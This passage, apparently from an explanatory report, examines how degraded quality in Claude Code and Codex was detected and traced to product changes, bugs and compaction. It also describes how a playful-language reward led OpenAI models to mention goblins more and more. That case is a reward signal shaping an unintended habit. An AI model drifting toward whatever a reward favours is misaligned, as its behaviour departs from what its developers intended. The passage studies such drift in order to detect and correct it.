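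An invented example shows why the early stage was hard to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and sending a question to the wrong server lowers the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong server, the average score falls by only 0.4 points. Detecting this drop at 3 standard errors takes about 180,000 questions before the fault and as many after it. If 16% of questions go to the wrong server, the score falls by 8 points, and about 510 questions in each group are enough.

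Even a large test could miss the fault if its questions didn't pass through the live system. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also developed tests that were better at telling working set-ups from faulty ones, added a check for unexpected characters, and planned better tools for investigating complaints. Its main problems were noise and testing outside the live systems. It does not report that anyone had gradually come to accept worse answers.

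A second set of complaints led to a similar finding in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug removed it again at every later turn, making the model forgetful and repetitive |
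| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The first change deliberately traded slightly lower intelligence, as measured in internal tests, for much shorter waits. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default. It reversed the decision after users said they would rather have the more capable setting and choose a faster one for simple tasks. The company had measured the loss correctly but misjudged how much of it users would accept.

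The bug in the second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

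The third change had passed several weeks of tests, but those tests were too narrow to reveal its effect. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. These wider tests existed or could have been built before release.

Each of the three changes was sudden, but because they affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Average quality could have fallen gradually as more users encountered at least one of the problems, so the shape of a decline in the average is weak evidence about its cause. Keeping a dated list of changes and comparing affected with unaffected users is more informative.

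Users again noticed first. The problem did not affect Anthropic's API, so an outside tester using it would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic responded by having more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and by testing every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model. It also introduced longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence.

### Declines without a single cause

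In the weeks around the launch of a new model in September 2025, more users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was performing worse. Its main product measures and the team's own use showed no such problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team investigated and found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team attributed the complaints to small faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

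One such feature was *compaction*. When a conversation becomes almost too long for the model, Codex asks it to write a summary and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and tests confirmed that performance fell each time a session used it. Suppose the agent completes 80% of tasks in ordinary sessions and 70% in compacted ones. If compacted sessions increase from 10% to 40% of all sessions, the average falls from 79% to 76%, even though neither kind of session has become worse. A fixed set of short tasks would not show this decline.

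The team also found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and the team recommended simpler set-ups. Tests of recent versions of the program and of two months of changes to its instructions found no decline.

Afterwards, the team improved how Codex summarises long conversations and warned users that repeated summaries could reduce accuracy. It also linked user feedback to the exact hardware that had handled each conversation, and moved all OpenAI employees to the same set-up as customers. However, the team did not measure how much each factor had contributed to the complaints. Users may also have started giving Codex harder tasks or judging it more strictly. Levari's results make stricter judgement plausible, but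 the team did not test for it.

The clearest gradual change in these reports is a harmless verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked for unusual verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed several mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

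These increases did not look especially alarming at the time. A large percentage increase in a rare word may still affect few answers, and one mention of a goblin in an answer does no harm. But such increases can compound across releases. If two more releases had each raised the use of "goblin" by another 175%, the word would have become almost 21 times as common as it was before GPT-5.1. Comparing each release only with the previous one would have shown the same 175% increase each time.

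With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a further increase in mentions of goblins, and OpenAI looked for the cause. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage playful language had favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. The habit also spread to responses without that personality.

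Part of the explanation is a feedback loop like those in other systems that learn from their own output. Training rewarded some playful answers that mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. Some of these answers then became examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. A passing preference could therefore enter the data from which a later model learned what a normal answer looks like.

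OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and use of the words rose again even though that model never had the personality. Employees noticed the habit when they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The company also built new tools for examining how its models' behaviour changes.

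Nobody was monitoring for goblins before people noticed them, so no monitor had absorbed the change into its baseline. Staff measured the early increase but considered it too minor to pursue. Once they knew which word to count, they could trace its growth across versions. Flattery or careless reasoning would be harder to trace, because neither has a single word to count and human judgements of both can shift.
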